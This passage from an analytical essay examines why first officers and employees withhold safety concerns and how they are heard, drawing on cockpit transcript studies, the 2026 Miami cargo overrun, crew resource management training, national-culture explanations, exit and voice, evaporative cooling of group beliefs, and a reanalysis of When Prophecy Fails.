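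This figure is more informative than most of those from offices and hospitals. It is a share of occasions, whereas Milliken's 85 percent is the share of interviewees who had kept quiet at least once. Unlike the 44 percent from Noort and colleagues, it did not have to be converted from a rating scale. But like those figures, it depends on memory and leaves out everyone who failed to see a problem. It also includes cabin crew, so the rate for first officers alone may not be half. If it is close to half, a first officer's silence gives a captain only modest evidence that nothing is wrong.

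The Turkish first officers gave more reasons, which the researchers sorted into 14 themes. Most of these fall under causes of silence found elsewhere. Some first officers feared that speaking up would damage a relationship, get them labelled, or start a conflict. Others deferred to the captain's experience, or didn't know the rules and procedures well enough to be sure that something was wrong. Some thought that speaking up would change nothing, or mentioned the captain's manner.

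The researchers relate these answers to Turkey's high power distance, the extent to which people in a society accept unequal power as normal. That may well play a part, but interviews in one country can't show it. Milliken and colleagues interviewed American office workers who gave many of the same reasons, so the reasons are evidently not peculiar to Turkey or aviation. The themes also don't measure how much each reason mattered, and 19 volunteers are too few to estimate it.

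People may also be unable or unwilling to give the true reason. A first officer who deferred to the captain so completely that he stopped doubting would not think he had withheld anything. One who was afraid may say instead that the captain was more experienced, because that sounds better. Stated reasons are therefore probably more reliable as a list of what can keep people quiet than as a ranking of those causes.

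First officers can also take control of the aircraft if the captain ignores a serious danger, but the pilots Becker surveyed seemed generally unwilling to use such hard interventions. Taking control is the most extreme way for a first officer to contradict the captain, and if he is wrong, he has overridden his commander without cause. So he needs to be much surer before taking control than before asking a question, and by the time he is sure there may be only seconds left.

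Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, asked first officers and captains about the atmosphere in the cockpit, and most agreed that the captain sets it. Most also reported that, as first officers, they had hesitated to share safety information, or had been silenced after sharing it, because the cockpit felt psychologically unsafe. Captains were once first officers, so many have experienced this themselves.

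A pilot who hesitated just once in a twenty-year career would count in that majority, so the finding is weak evidence of how common silence is on any one flight. It also combines pilots who hesitated to speak with pilots whom the captain silenced. Those who hesitated might have spoken if they had felt safer or been surer of their facts. Those who were silenced had already spoken up, as the manual asked, and encouragement would not have helped them unless the captain was willing to listen.

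## Concerns that are voiced but not acted on, and what crew training changed

Some of the pilots Perkins and colleagues surveyed had spoken up, but their captains silenced them. The problem in these cases was with safety listening, which is how others act on, acknowledge, reject or ignore a voiced concern.

In 2021, Noort and colleagues used cockpit recordings to study how often crews voice concerns before an accident and how their colleagues respond. They found only two accidents out of 172 in which nobody in the flight crew voiced a concern, which is evidence against blaming crashes on silent co-pilots.

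### What the crews said

Noort and colleagues gathered 372 transcripts from three online databases and removed duplicates, unusable transcripts and those not in English. The remaining 172 covered accidents from 1962 to 2018 on airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else begins. The assistants counted a turn as voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or showed concern. Routine talk, such as reading a checklist, did not count unless it included a concern.

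For each concern, the assistants looked at the next three turns and scored the response.

| Response | Score | Example from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | 2 | First officer says they can't reach any airport; captain tells him to declare an emergency |
| Acknowledgement | 1 | First officer doubts they will get much of an engine run-up before takeoff; captain agrees |
| No response | 0 | First officer says the aircraft is low on its approach path; the talk moves on |
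| Rejection | −1 | First officer says they look too high for the runway; captain says it's okay now |

On average, concerns made up about 14 percent of an accident's turns, and responses to them scored 0.89, slightly below the score for an acknowledgement. Colleagues responded well to every concern in 82 accidents. In 33 others they responded badly more than once, and as many as 33 times in a single accident.

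A crew that ignored every concern would have the same average score, 0, as a crew that acted on one concern and rejected two. The 14 percent figure for the share of turns that counted as concerns is also rough. Noort and colleagues checked the assistants' agreement on two transcripts, containing 291 turns, and got 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By the formula for that scale, two coders must have disagreed on at least 19 percent of the turns, which is more than the share that counted as concerns.

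### Does this clear the silent co-pilot?

Noort and colleagues conclude that researchers were wrong to assume that accidents happen mainly because people don't speak up. They are right that complete silence is rare, but the "all but two" finding is weaker than it sounds.

The count includes remarks by the captain. If the captain mentioned the thunderstorm ahead and the first officer said nothing during the whole approach, the flight still counts as one on which the crew spoke up.

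A remark also counts no matter how late it comes. The table's example of immediate action is from United 173. The first officer said "We can't make anything" when the engines were already failing, the captain told him to send a mayday call, and the exchange received the highest possible score for listening. A warning that could have saved the aircraft was needed at least ten minutes earlier. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot said there were a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to do anything about it, and 24 people died.

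The third weakness is that a single remark is enough to take an accident out of the silent group, and most accidents offer several chances to make one. In the survey by Bienefeld and Grote, aircrew said they had stayed silent on half of the occasions when they should have spoken. Suppose this is accurate, an accident typically offers seven such occasions, and the crew's choices are independent. The chance that the crew stays silent on all seven is then 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128. At that rate, one or two of 172 accidents would be wholly silent, and Noort and colleagues found two. Seven is a modest guess, since the assistants scored 1,090 responses in 158 accidents, or about seven voiced concerns in each, even before counting those withheld.

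Noort and colleagues measured the share of accidents in which crews voiced at least one concern, so crews could be withholding half of their concerns and still produce this result. They contrast it with the earlier estimate that people raise 44 percent of their concerns, but the two figures measure different things. They also acknowledge that they couldn't measure silence, since a transcript doesn't show whether a quiet pilot had a concern.

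#### The challenges that worked

Like the NTSB's sample, these transcripts leave out every flight on which a challenge worked. Suppose captains heed 99 of every 100 challenges, and every challenge they don't heed ends in a crash. Ten thousand challenges would then produce 100 crashes, and all 100 transcripts would contain a failed challenge, although only 1 percent of challenges failed. The study therefore can't show that speaking up is ineffective.

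The same selection should bias the sample against Noort and colleagues' main finding, though. If silence is dangerous, silent crews should be more common in accidents than on ordinary flights. Only two turned up, which is good evidence that crews rarely say nothing at all about a danger, whether or not an accident follows.

The study conflicts less with the rest of the aviation evidence than its conclusion suggests. The NTSB found unchallenged errors in 31 of 37 American accidents, but an accident can easily include both a voiced concern and several unvoiced ones. Poor listening by captains could also help explain why the captain is so often flying when things go wrong. Noort and colleagues report that junior crew got worse responses than captains, but the statistics printed for that comparison contradict one another, so it is weak evidence.

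### Why captains miss warnings

The transcripts show different kinds of bad listening, some unrelated to arrogance. On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight that stalled, the flight engineer said they weren't getting their airspeed back and then said "keep your airspeed up". The captain was searching for a strobe light that marked the way to the runway, and asked where it was. On TWA 514, which crashed into the ground, the first officer complained that the altitude reading kept jumping around and that watching it gave him a headache. The captain was looking for the ground.

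Both captains were concentrating hard on something else. A person in that state may not take in a remark made in the same tone as the rest of the conversation, so the first officer may need to say the captain's name or touch his arm before giving the message. The captain who replied "Now it's okay" had plainly heard. To persuade him, a first officer would have had to give a reason, such as the altitude they should have been at by that point, or cite a rule.

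Noort and colleagues also found that crews voiced fewer concerns in accidents with worse listening. This fits what Milliken's interviewees said about thinking twice after a bad reception. But the test compared whole accidents and didn't track what a person said after a rejection. Listening also explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Sudden emergencies would produce the same pattern even if poor listening discouraged nobody. If an engine catches fire, everyone talks about the danger and acts on it, so voice and listening are both high.

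Proper responses to every concern did not prevent 82 of the accidents. Some of those aircraft could not have been saved. The first officer of SAS 751 said several times that the engines had a problem, and his colleagues agreed, but the engines had sucked in ice from the wings and nobody could repair them in flight.

Researchers can learn more by including flights that ended well. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Reader and Gillespie (2025) studied 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses and classified how crew members responded to concerns. They argue that engaging with a concern gives a crew an accurate shared picture of the danger, and that researchers should judge listening by what people do, because asking about their attitudes is less accurate. This is sensible advice for any organisation, since most managers would say they welcome criticism.

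### The Miami cargo crash

On 6 September 2026, a Boeing 767 carrying packages for Amazon ran off the end of a runway at Miami and hit a van, killing five people in it. Both pilots survived. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026) gives a provisional timeline from the recorders, which is easier to follow when counted from touchdown.

| Seconds before or after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
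| 71 before | One pilot asks for more flap; the other warns that they are too fast, and repeats this until the end |
| 33 before | Automatic warning that the aircraft is sinking too quickly, repeated seven seconds later |
| 17 before | Automatic "too low terrain" warning, sounding four times |
| 10 before | A pilot asks for the final flap setting |
| 16 after | A pilot calls for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away |
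| 21 after | The aircraft leaves the pavement |

The NTSB heard no "consistent verbal response" to the remarks about speed. Its September summary did not identify the speakers, but CBS News' *First officer warned that Amazon cargo plane was coming in too fast* (2026) reports that the preliminary report of 1 October attributes the warnings to the first officer. If so, the captain was probably flying, since the pilot at the controls normally asks for the flaps.

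The case looks like one of poor listening, but the preliminary report lists no cause, and the investigation could take more than a year. The NTSB has not yet released the full transcript, so it isn't known whether the first officer said something like "we're fast" or told the captain to go around. In NPR's *A pilot of the Amazon cargo plane in Miami crash warned it*, Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the US Transportation Department, wondered whether the first officer had challenged the captain firmly enough, and the former airline pilot Steve Arroyo suggested that the pilot at the controls may have been too absorbed in the landing to answer. Because both pilots survived, investigators can ask the captain what he heard, which they can't do in most fatal crashes.

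Lieb (2026) reports in *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind before Amazon cargo plane* that the air traffic controller also didn't tell the crew about the wind, although the rules required it when the wind was behind a landing aircraft. Four minutes earlier, the controller had told another flight about gusts of up to 25 mph. The aircraft touched down at 184 mph, about three quarters of a mile along the runway. The two pilots had first flown together that day, like many of the crews in the NTSB's older study.

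The captain outranked the first officer and had more flying hours, 7,145 to 2,655, but The Standard's *Pilot pressed on with landing despite warnings in Miami cargo crash* reports that he had qualified on the 767 only in May 2026, thirteen months after the first officer. A captain who judged a warning by the other pilot's total hours would have undervalued it.

Flying's *Operator of Crashed Prime Air 767 Faced Safety Concerns* reports allegations by former employees that the airline's owners discouraged staff from reporting problems. Nothing published so far connects these allegations with what happened in the cockpit.

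#### Two other landings

As in Miami, a first officer spoke up and the captain carried on when a United jet landed at Newark on 3 May 2026. The jet struck a light pole, and debris hit a truck and slightly injured its driver. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the first officer told investigators he had warned the captain they were "slow and a little low", but hadn't processed the information fast enough to call for a go-around. Despite the warning, the captain thought the aircraft was in a safe position to land, according to NPR's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark* (2026). A go-around call would not have left that judgement to him.

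In September 2025, a regional jet with 53 people on board ran off a wet runway at Roanoke, Virginia, and a bed of crushable material stopped it without injuring anyone. The first officer had explicitly tried twice to get the captain to abandon the landing, as Muntean reports in *First officer twice tried to stop botched landing before plane skidded off*. Under FAA guidance from 2010, the crew must break off a landing at once if either pilot calls for a go-around, so the captain had no discretion to continue. Making first officers more assertive would not have changed much on that flight.

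### From a NASA workshop to every airline

The idea that airlines should train crews in this exchange took hold in 1979. After United 173, the NTSB asked the FAA to press airlines to teach captains a more participative management style and the rest of the crew assertiveness. NASA researchers had found that many crashes came from failures of leadership, communication and decision-making among pilots who could fly well. That same year, NASA held an industry workshop on managing resources on the flight deck, which meant everything a crew could draw on, including the knowledge of the other people in the cockpit.

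United started the first full programme in cockpit resource management (CRM) in 1981. The course borrowed from seminars for corporate managers and had pilots examine their own leadership styles. Some pilots hated it and called it charm school. In 1999, Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying these courses, and two colleagues described how they had changed since then. "Cockpit" became "crew" as airlines brought in cabin staff and others. Instructors spent less time on personality and more on particular skills, such as how to brief a crew or question a decision. Later versions assumed that every crew makes mistakes and taught pilots to catch them early. Since 1998, the FAA has required American airlines to train their crews in CRM.

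A typical programme combines classroom teaching with a full simulated flight. The crew deals with a developing problem without the instructor intervening, and afterwards they review what each of them said and when. Captains learn to open a flight by inviting corrections, which is useful when the two pilots have just met. In the simulated-surgery trial, most students spoke up after the surgeon had encouraged them to, which suggests that such invitations matter.

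#### Raising the stakes step by step

First officers learn to make a challenge stronger if the captain doesn't respond. One version, which the airline captain and psychologist Robert Besco proposed in the 1990s, is PACE, short for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. For an approach that is too fast, it might go like this:

| Step | What the first officer might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Are you happy with this speed?" |
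| Alert | "We're 25 knots fast, and the runway's wet." |
| Challenge | "Captain, we won't stop in time. We should go around." |
| Emergency | "Go around now." If the captain still doesn't respond, "I have control." |

The ladder deals with several of the reasons for silence. It starts with a question, which does little harm if the concern is mistaken, so a first officer can speak up while he is still unsure. He doesn't have to decide in advance whether he would be willing to take over the aircraft. The captain has learned the same ladder, so he can recognise the third step as a sign that his colleague is seriously worried and not just being difficult.

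Many airlines add a rule that if the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges, the other pilot must assume he is incapacitated and take control. Because the rule treats the captain as ill, the first officer doesn't have to imply that he is incompetent. Becker's survey found that pilots are still reluctant to take control.

Raising a concern in steps also takes time. The Miami crew had 71 seconds between the first warning and touchdown, which is enough for four sentences. The first officer at Newark, by his own account, had too little time to get beyond the second step. An automatic go-around, in which either pilot's call is enough to abandon the landing, suits the last moments before touchdown better than escalation does. A first officer then only has to think that the landing might be unsafe, since a mistaken go-around usually just uses some fuel and delays the arrival.

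### Does the training work?

Defenders of crew resource management (CRM) training often cite United 232. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulic systems that moved the controls. The captain, Al Haynes, asked everyone for ideas and let an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steer by working the throttles of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived a crash landing that could easily have killed them all. Haynes credited the training, but nobody can say how the same crew would have behaved without it.

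In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not establish that it made flying safer. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

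These results are encouraging, but pilots in a simulator know an instructor is watching. A first officer who challenges the captain there is doing what the course requires, and a captain who listens graciously is also being assessed.

The lack of evidence on accidents is unsurprising because accidents are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has a serious accident once every two million flights, or every four years on average. If training halved the risk, it would have one every eight years on average, and it would take decades to tell the improvement from luck. By then the airline would have replaced its aircraft and most of its pilots, which could also have changed the accident rate.

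#### What changed after 1981

Noort and colleagues examined the question using their transcripts, treating 1981 as the year CRM began. They expected crews to voice more concerns after that, but the share of turns containing a concern fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year across the years studied, and it was lower after 1981 than before.

They suggest that better listening may have made it unnecessary to repeat a warning. That's possible, since a first officer whose captain responds to the first remark will make fewer of them. They also suggest that the training prevented accidents, so the flights on which it worked best dropped out of the data. But the decline may also have more ordinary causes. Flight engineers, whose job was largely to watch for faults, gradually disappeared from cockpits. Early recorders kept only the last half hour of sound, while the one in the Miami aircraft held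 more than two hours. If newer transcripts include more of the uneventful part of the flight, concerns will make up a smaller share of the speaking turns even if crews voice just as many.

Noort and colleagues also report that listening improved over time, with 1981 as a turning point. This result would matter most for CRM, but the printed statistics don't support it. The article reports F(1, 133) = 1.685, p < .001, yet an F at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. One of the numbers may be a misprint, but the improvement is best treated as unproven until someone reanalyses the data.

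Even a solid improvement after 1981 would be hard to credit to CRM. Airlines adopted the training at different times, some many years later, and much else in aviation changed during the 1980s. Comparing airlines that adopted early with those that adopted late would be a fairer test.

Training hasn't ended the problem. Perkins and colleagues published their survey about forty years after the first courses, and most of the pilots in it had still hesitated to speak or had met a captain who silenced them. In the accidents that Noort and colleagues studied, the odds that investigators blamed poor interaction within the crew rose by about 6.5 percent a year. This may be partly because engineers had eliminated many mechanical failures, which left human ones as a larger share of the rest. Investigators who had learned about CRM may also have become readier to notice when a crew did it badly.

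### Is it national culture?

Malcolm Gladwell offered a different explanation in his popular 2008 book *Outliers*. He pointed out that between 1988 and 1998, Korean Air lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, against 0.27 for United. He attributed this largely to Korea's high power distance. In his account, Korean first officers had grown up in a culture that required them to address superiors indirectly, so they only hinted at problems they should have raised forcefully.

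Gladwell's main example was Korean Air 801, which hit a hill while approaching Guam in 1997, killing 228 people. The flight engineer had remarked that the weather radar had helped them a lot, which Gladwell interpreted as a warning about the weather. About six seconds before impact, the first officer proposed breaking off the approach. The NTSB blamed the captain for the way he flew the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer for failing to monitor and cross-check him. It also cited the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's decision to restrict a ground system that could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low. Deference to the captain may have contributed, but the recording can't show how much.

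Gladwell also discussed Avianca 52, a Colombian airliner that ran out of fuel near New York in 1990 after its first officer failed to tell controllers plainly that it was an emergency. United 173 had run out of fuel over Oregon in 1978 after its crew gave the captain similarly indirect warnings, but people did not blame that crash on American culture.

#### What the transcripts show about rank and country

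Noort and colleagues tested the idea using the power distance scores that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede assigned to countries, which run from 11 to 104 in their sample. They found that junior crew voiced fewer concerns on airlines from countries with high scores, as Gladwell would predict, but captains on those airlines voiced more.

However, a rise of 50 points cut the odds that a given turn by a junior crew member contained a concern by a factor of only about 1.5, which would lower a starting share of 14 percent to about 10 percent. The United States scores 40 and South Korea 60, and that 20-point gap would lower the share from 14 percent to a little over 12. A difference of that size seems unlikely to explain much of an accident rate more than seventeen times as high.

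Counting turns may understate the effect, because it treats a hint and a shouted command as equal, and Gladwell's argument is mostly about hints. But captains in countries with high power distance did not respond worse to junior crew than captains elsewhere, which is harder to reconcile with his argument. If accepting inequality makes juniors timid and seniors dismissive, the recordings showed only the timidity.

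Investigators attributed accidents to crew interaction more often in countries with high power distance. A 20-point gap raised the odds of that attribution by a factor of about 1.8. This could mean that crews in those countries work together less well, or that investigators who have heard the theory are quicker to apply it to a Korean or Colombian crew.

The American evidence also counts against any strong version of the claim. The United States scores fairly low on power distance, yet its first officers favoured hints, and its crews left errors unchallenged in most of the accidents that the NTSB studied. The captain was flying no more often in Becker's worldwide sample of accidents and other serious events than in the NTSB's American sample, though the two samples differ too much for a close comparison. A steep hierarchy in the cockpit seems to be enough to produce the behaviour, even when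 the society outside is less hierarchical.

#### What a country score can't measure

Noort and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in Hofstede's scores. A single number for a country doesn't show how much its people differ, and critics such as Brendan McSweeney have argued since 2002 that the scores don't measure national culture at all. Hofstede based most of the original scores on surveys of IBM employees around 1970, who may have differed from pilots in the same country even then.

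The study also had to score each crew by the country where the airline was registered, since the transcripts don't give the pilots' nationalities. Many airlines employ captains from abroad, so two Australians flying for a Gulf carrier would get the Gulf country's score. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, as Noort and colleagues point out, so the influence of culture may be stronger than they measured. The sample may bias the result in less predictable ways, because it includes only transcripts available in English and averages about four accidents per country.

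Studies that compare accident rates across countries avoid some of these problems, but they have a worse one because they do not record what crews said. Enomoto and Geisler reported in 2017 that accidents were more common where power distance was higher, but they had to assume that silence in the cockpit was the link. Poor countries often have high power distance scores, and also older aircraft, worse airports and weaker regulators. Adjusting for wealth only partly separates the effects of these factors from the effect of power distance.

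Korean Air's history is similarly ambiguous. After 1999 the airline went two decades without a fatal accident, and Gladwell regarded this as proof that a company can overcome its cultural inheritance. Among other changes, he emphasised that Korean Air made its crews use English, a language without Korean's many levels of deference. But the airline also brought in outside experts and overhauled its training. Koreans did not become much less respectful of rank in those few years, so the recovery shows that national culture doesn't condemn an airline to crash, but it can't show that culture caused the earlier crashes.

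Noort and colleagues found that the trends in voice and listening were strongest in countries with low power distance, and concluded that airlines elsewhere need a CRM course adapted to their own culture. The trends are too uncertain to support that conclusion, but adapting the course is still reasonable because its early lessons came from seminars for American managers. A first officer who could not imagine telling a captain that he is wrong may still be able to make a call that the company's rules require, if the captain has learned that the same rules require him to obey it.

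## Doubters who leave quietly

Unlike a first officer in flight, members of most groups can leave when they disagree, and many go without saying why. One of Milliken's interviewees described an internet consulting firm where staff quit over a problem. The firm lost what they knew about the problem, and a larger share of those who stayed could tolerate it.

### Complaining or going

People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave it, or they can stay and complain. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, called these responses exit and voice. Economists had usually relied on exit to correct the problem, because a firm that loses customers has to improve or close. Hirschman pointed out that the first people to leave are often the ones who would have complained the most.

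Albert Hirschman got the idea for *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* from the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways no longer heard from their most demanding customers. The government covered the lost revenue, so the managers had little reason to mind losing them.

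State schools can lose their critics in the same way. Suppose 20 of a school's 200 families would campaign for better teaching, and 15 of them move their children to a private school. The school has lost 7.5 percent of its families but three quarters of its campaigners. The head teacher sees slightly smaller classes, gets far fewer complaints, and may conclude that the school is improving.

Hirschman wanted people to remain free to leave groups, because a complaint carries more weight if the person making it could go elsewhere, and someone with no way out may not dare to complain. He thought loyalty could help, because a member who is attached to a group will put off leaving and try to change it first. Loyalty doesn't have this effect if she is too loyal to see the group's faults.

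Albert Hirschman thought Americans were especially inclined to leave. Their forebears had left Europe instead of staying to change it, and he suspected that this helped explain why observers found Americans so conformist. "Why raise your voice in contradiction and get yourself into trouble", he asked, if you can always go somewhere else? He offered no measurements to support this speculation about national character. His case was firmer for poor regions that lose their most talented people. Spokesmen for southern Italy and north-eastern Brazil regarded emigration as a "hemorrhage" of talent, even if the emigrants did well.

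His argument works only where the sharpest critics also find it easiest to leave. That is often true of skilled staff, whom other employers want. It is less true of a 58-year-old technician who understands an old machine better than anyone else but would lose part of his pension by resigning.

#### Quitting before leaving

Members often stop speaking up some time before they leave. Ethan Burris, James Detert and Dan Chiaburu called this "quitting before leaving" in a 2008 paper. They found that employees who felt detached from their organisation offered fewer suggestions for improving it, and that this detachment helped explain why badly led employees spoke up less.

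This follows from the rule for one speaker. If the engineer in that example thinks there is an even chance she will have left before anybody benefits, her expected share of the benefit halves, and the confidence she needs before speaking is worthwhile rises from 27 to 44 percent. If she has already accepted another job, she gains nothing from a better design and will speak only out of goodwill.

The detachment may also result from speaking up. An employee whose boss brushed off two warnings has a reason both to stop giving them and to look for another job. In either case, the group has already lost her criticism by the time her resignation prompts a manager to ask questions.

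### How average confidence rises when nobody changes their mind

Departures also change what the remaining group believes on average. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compares this to a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms. They trap the atoms behind an energy barrier that only the fastest can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than an average share of the energy, so the remaining cloud gets colder. In the analogy, the doubters are the fast atoms, and a colder group is more fanatical.

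Suppose 100 people are working on a plan. Sixty of them are 90 percent confident it will work, and forty are 40 percent confident. Their average confidence is (60 × 90 + 40 × 40)/100, or 70 percent.

| Who leaves | Members remaining | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 70% |
| 20 doubters | 80 | 77.5% |
| All 40 doubters | 60 | 90% |
| 12 believers and 8 doubters | 80 | 70% |
| 20 believers | 80 | 65% |

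Nobody has changed their mind in any of these cases. A director who surveys the staff every year may see confidence rise from 70 to 90 percent because doubters have left, and mistakenly think that the project has answered its critics.

The last two rows show that departures don't always make a group more extreme. If believers and doubters leave at the same rate, the average stays the same. If a political party's most fervent members leave, perhaps because they find it too timid, the party becomes more moderate. So evaporative cooling depends on doubters finding membership less comfortable than believers do. This seems likely in a group that exists to promote a belief, but less likely in an accounting department.

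Yudkowsky thinks that departures can also change the minds of those who remain, because they hear fewer objections. Suppose that at each meeting everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the group's average. With all forty doubters present, someone who is 90 percent confident drops to 88 percent after the first meeting. Without them, she stays at 90 percent. Averaging alone could never take the group above 90 percent. To go higher, the believers would have to give one another new reasons for confidence while nobody offered reasons for doubt.

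#### Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky once belonged to a mailing list where a small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the discussion moved substantially to the left. The members who stopped posting had the same effect on the discussion as those who left, but a membership count would still have included them.

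Yudkowsky's other main example is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. He says that a scandal over Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden led many followers to break away with Branden and support an "open system" of her philosophy, which left a more fanatical core. This account combines two separate splits. Rand broke with Branden in 1968, and the philosopher David Kelley set out the "open system" after a different quarrel some twenty years later. Both splits may have driven out moderates, but Yudkowsky relies on the reputation of those who stayed rather than any measure of their beliefs before and after.

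He advises leaders to delay an expulsion until well after it seems justified, because once a group removes its most extreme dissenter, somebody else becomes the odd one out and may be the next to go. He also suspects that a member who disagrees with everything protects people with milder doubts by making them stand out less. Asch's experiments support this, since even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority made it easier for participants to give the right answer.

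Keeping every doubter also has a drawback. Yudkowsky cites the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science makes real progress only when its members stop explaining the basics to outsiders. A physics seminar that had to satisfy someone who rejected calculus would never reach its subject. The doubters worth keeping understand the work well enough to find flaws in it, but a group that wants to be rid of them can easily claim that they don't understand it.

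### Why insiders find every critic unconvincing

Some doubters leave before they have really joined. In a blog post quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell described how this can mislead the people who stay. His examples of unusual claims were that AI safety research is the best use of the world's charitable money and talent, and that Sikhism is true. Someone who encounters such a claim hears a first argument for it. If it doesn't convince her, she usually loses interest. If it does, she raises her next objection, the believers answer it with a second argument, and so on.

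Suppose that 1,000 people start, that a claim rests on five arguments, and that 70 percent of those who hear each argument accept it.

| Argument | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Second | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| Third | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| Fourth | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| Fifth | 240 | 168 | 72 |

The 168 people who accept all five arguments agree with one another completely. Each of the 832 dropouts rejected an argument, and the 168 can truthfully reply that 70 percent of those who heard that argument found it sound. Yet if all 1,000 had heard all five arguments and judged each one separately, only 17 percent would have accepted the whole case.

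The believers also tend to overrate the arguments. Trammell assumes that an argument's apparent strength is its true strength plus some random error, so people who accept a middling argument are disproportionately those to whom it looked better than it was. If the errors follow a bell curve and 70 percent of listeners accept an argument, those who accept it overrate it by about half a standard deviation on average. The 168 have accepted five arguments in a row, so they tend to overrate all five even though none of them reasoned carelessly.

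#### What an outsider can infer

An outsider learns almost nothing from the insiders' agreement, because everyone who disagreed has left. She could learn something from how many left. Suppose that 1,000 people hear five arguments in turn, and anyone who is not persuaded by an argument leaves. If each argument persuades 80 percent of its listeners when the claim is true but only 60 percent when it is false, about 328 believers will remain if the claim is true and about 78 if it is false. The remaining group is unanimous in both cases, so an outsider who has met only the believers cannot tell which case she is in, but she easily could if she also knew that 1,000 people started.

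The filter also doesn't show that the insiders are wrong. Almost all chemists believe in atoms, and a student who found the evidence for atoms unconvincing would probably have dropped chemistry. But few students drop it for that reason, which anyone could check by asking those who leave.

The best test would be to have randomly chosen people hear the whole case, whether or not the early arguments convinced them. Trammell expects most of them would remain unpersuaded by a claim that had survived only through filtering. An organisation could run a small version of this test by paying a few competent strangers to read everything about a disputed plan and write down where, if anywhere, they stopped believing it.

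#### Objections to the filter

A reader who commented on Trammell's argument had come to take the risks of AI more seriously over four years, partly because people who dismissed those risks seemed to miss the main points. But some critics would miss those points even if the risks weren't serious, because someone who gave up at the second argument can't be expected to have an answer to the fifth. The reader's observation is better evidence if critics misunderstand even the arguments they have heard.

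Another commenter noticed that the model makes believers too easy to convert. If 30 percent of the 168 would reject any new argument, a sound objection that none of them had heard should win over about 50 people. In practice, committed believers in an unusual view rarely change their minds that easily. The commenter suspected that some shared bias had led them to accept the whole series. In the extreme case, that bias would make the same 700 people accept every argument, all 300 dropouts would leave at the first one, and the remaining believers would be very hard to persuade.

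Real groups probably fall between these extremes, but Trammell offers only a model, and nobody seems to have counted how many people drop out at each step of a real case.

### The flying saucer that never came

Yudkowsky proposed evaporative cooling to explain why a religious group's faith sometimes seems to grow stronger after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

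The psychologists and several paid observers had joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. When nothing happened, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists reported that her followers, who had done little to win converts before, then eagerly sought publicity.

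*When Prophecy Fails* used cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, to explain why a flying-saucer group became more fervent after its prophecy failed. Followers who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could not bear to think it false, so they sought reassurance by persuading others. Yudkowsky suggested that the group might have become more fervent even if no individual had, because relative sceptics were the most likely to leave. One member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

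In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly argues that there was no increase in fervour to explain. He read the researchers' notes, which had recently become available in an archive, and UFO magazines of the time. He found that Martin's most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had been spreading her message for months before the flood was due. They sent out her writings, published the prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and pressed teenage visitors to believe.

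The group broke up soon afterwards. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

Kelly also shows how much the researchers interfered. The group believed Riecken was spiritually important and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed and walked out of the house. He then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the reprieve. In Asch's experiments, a partner's earlier support had little effect once he joined the majority. Riecken, the most prominent doubter in the room, had just made the same switch.

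#### What remains of the example

The departures fit Yudkowsky's idea fairly well, since the weakly attached seem to have left first. The psychologists counted 33 people who had attended the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven were somewhat doubtful and eighteen were hardly members at all. A newcomer they called Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. Several others left before the last deadline passed.

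But the committed members then dispersed too, so no fervent core remained whose beliefs could be compared with the original group's. The paid observers make even the early weeks hard to interpret. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, an article on Kelly's work, puts the researchers and their observers at a third of the membership, and they had a reason to stay even if they didn't believe.

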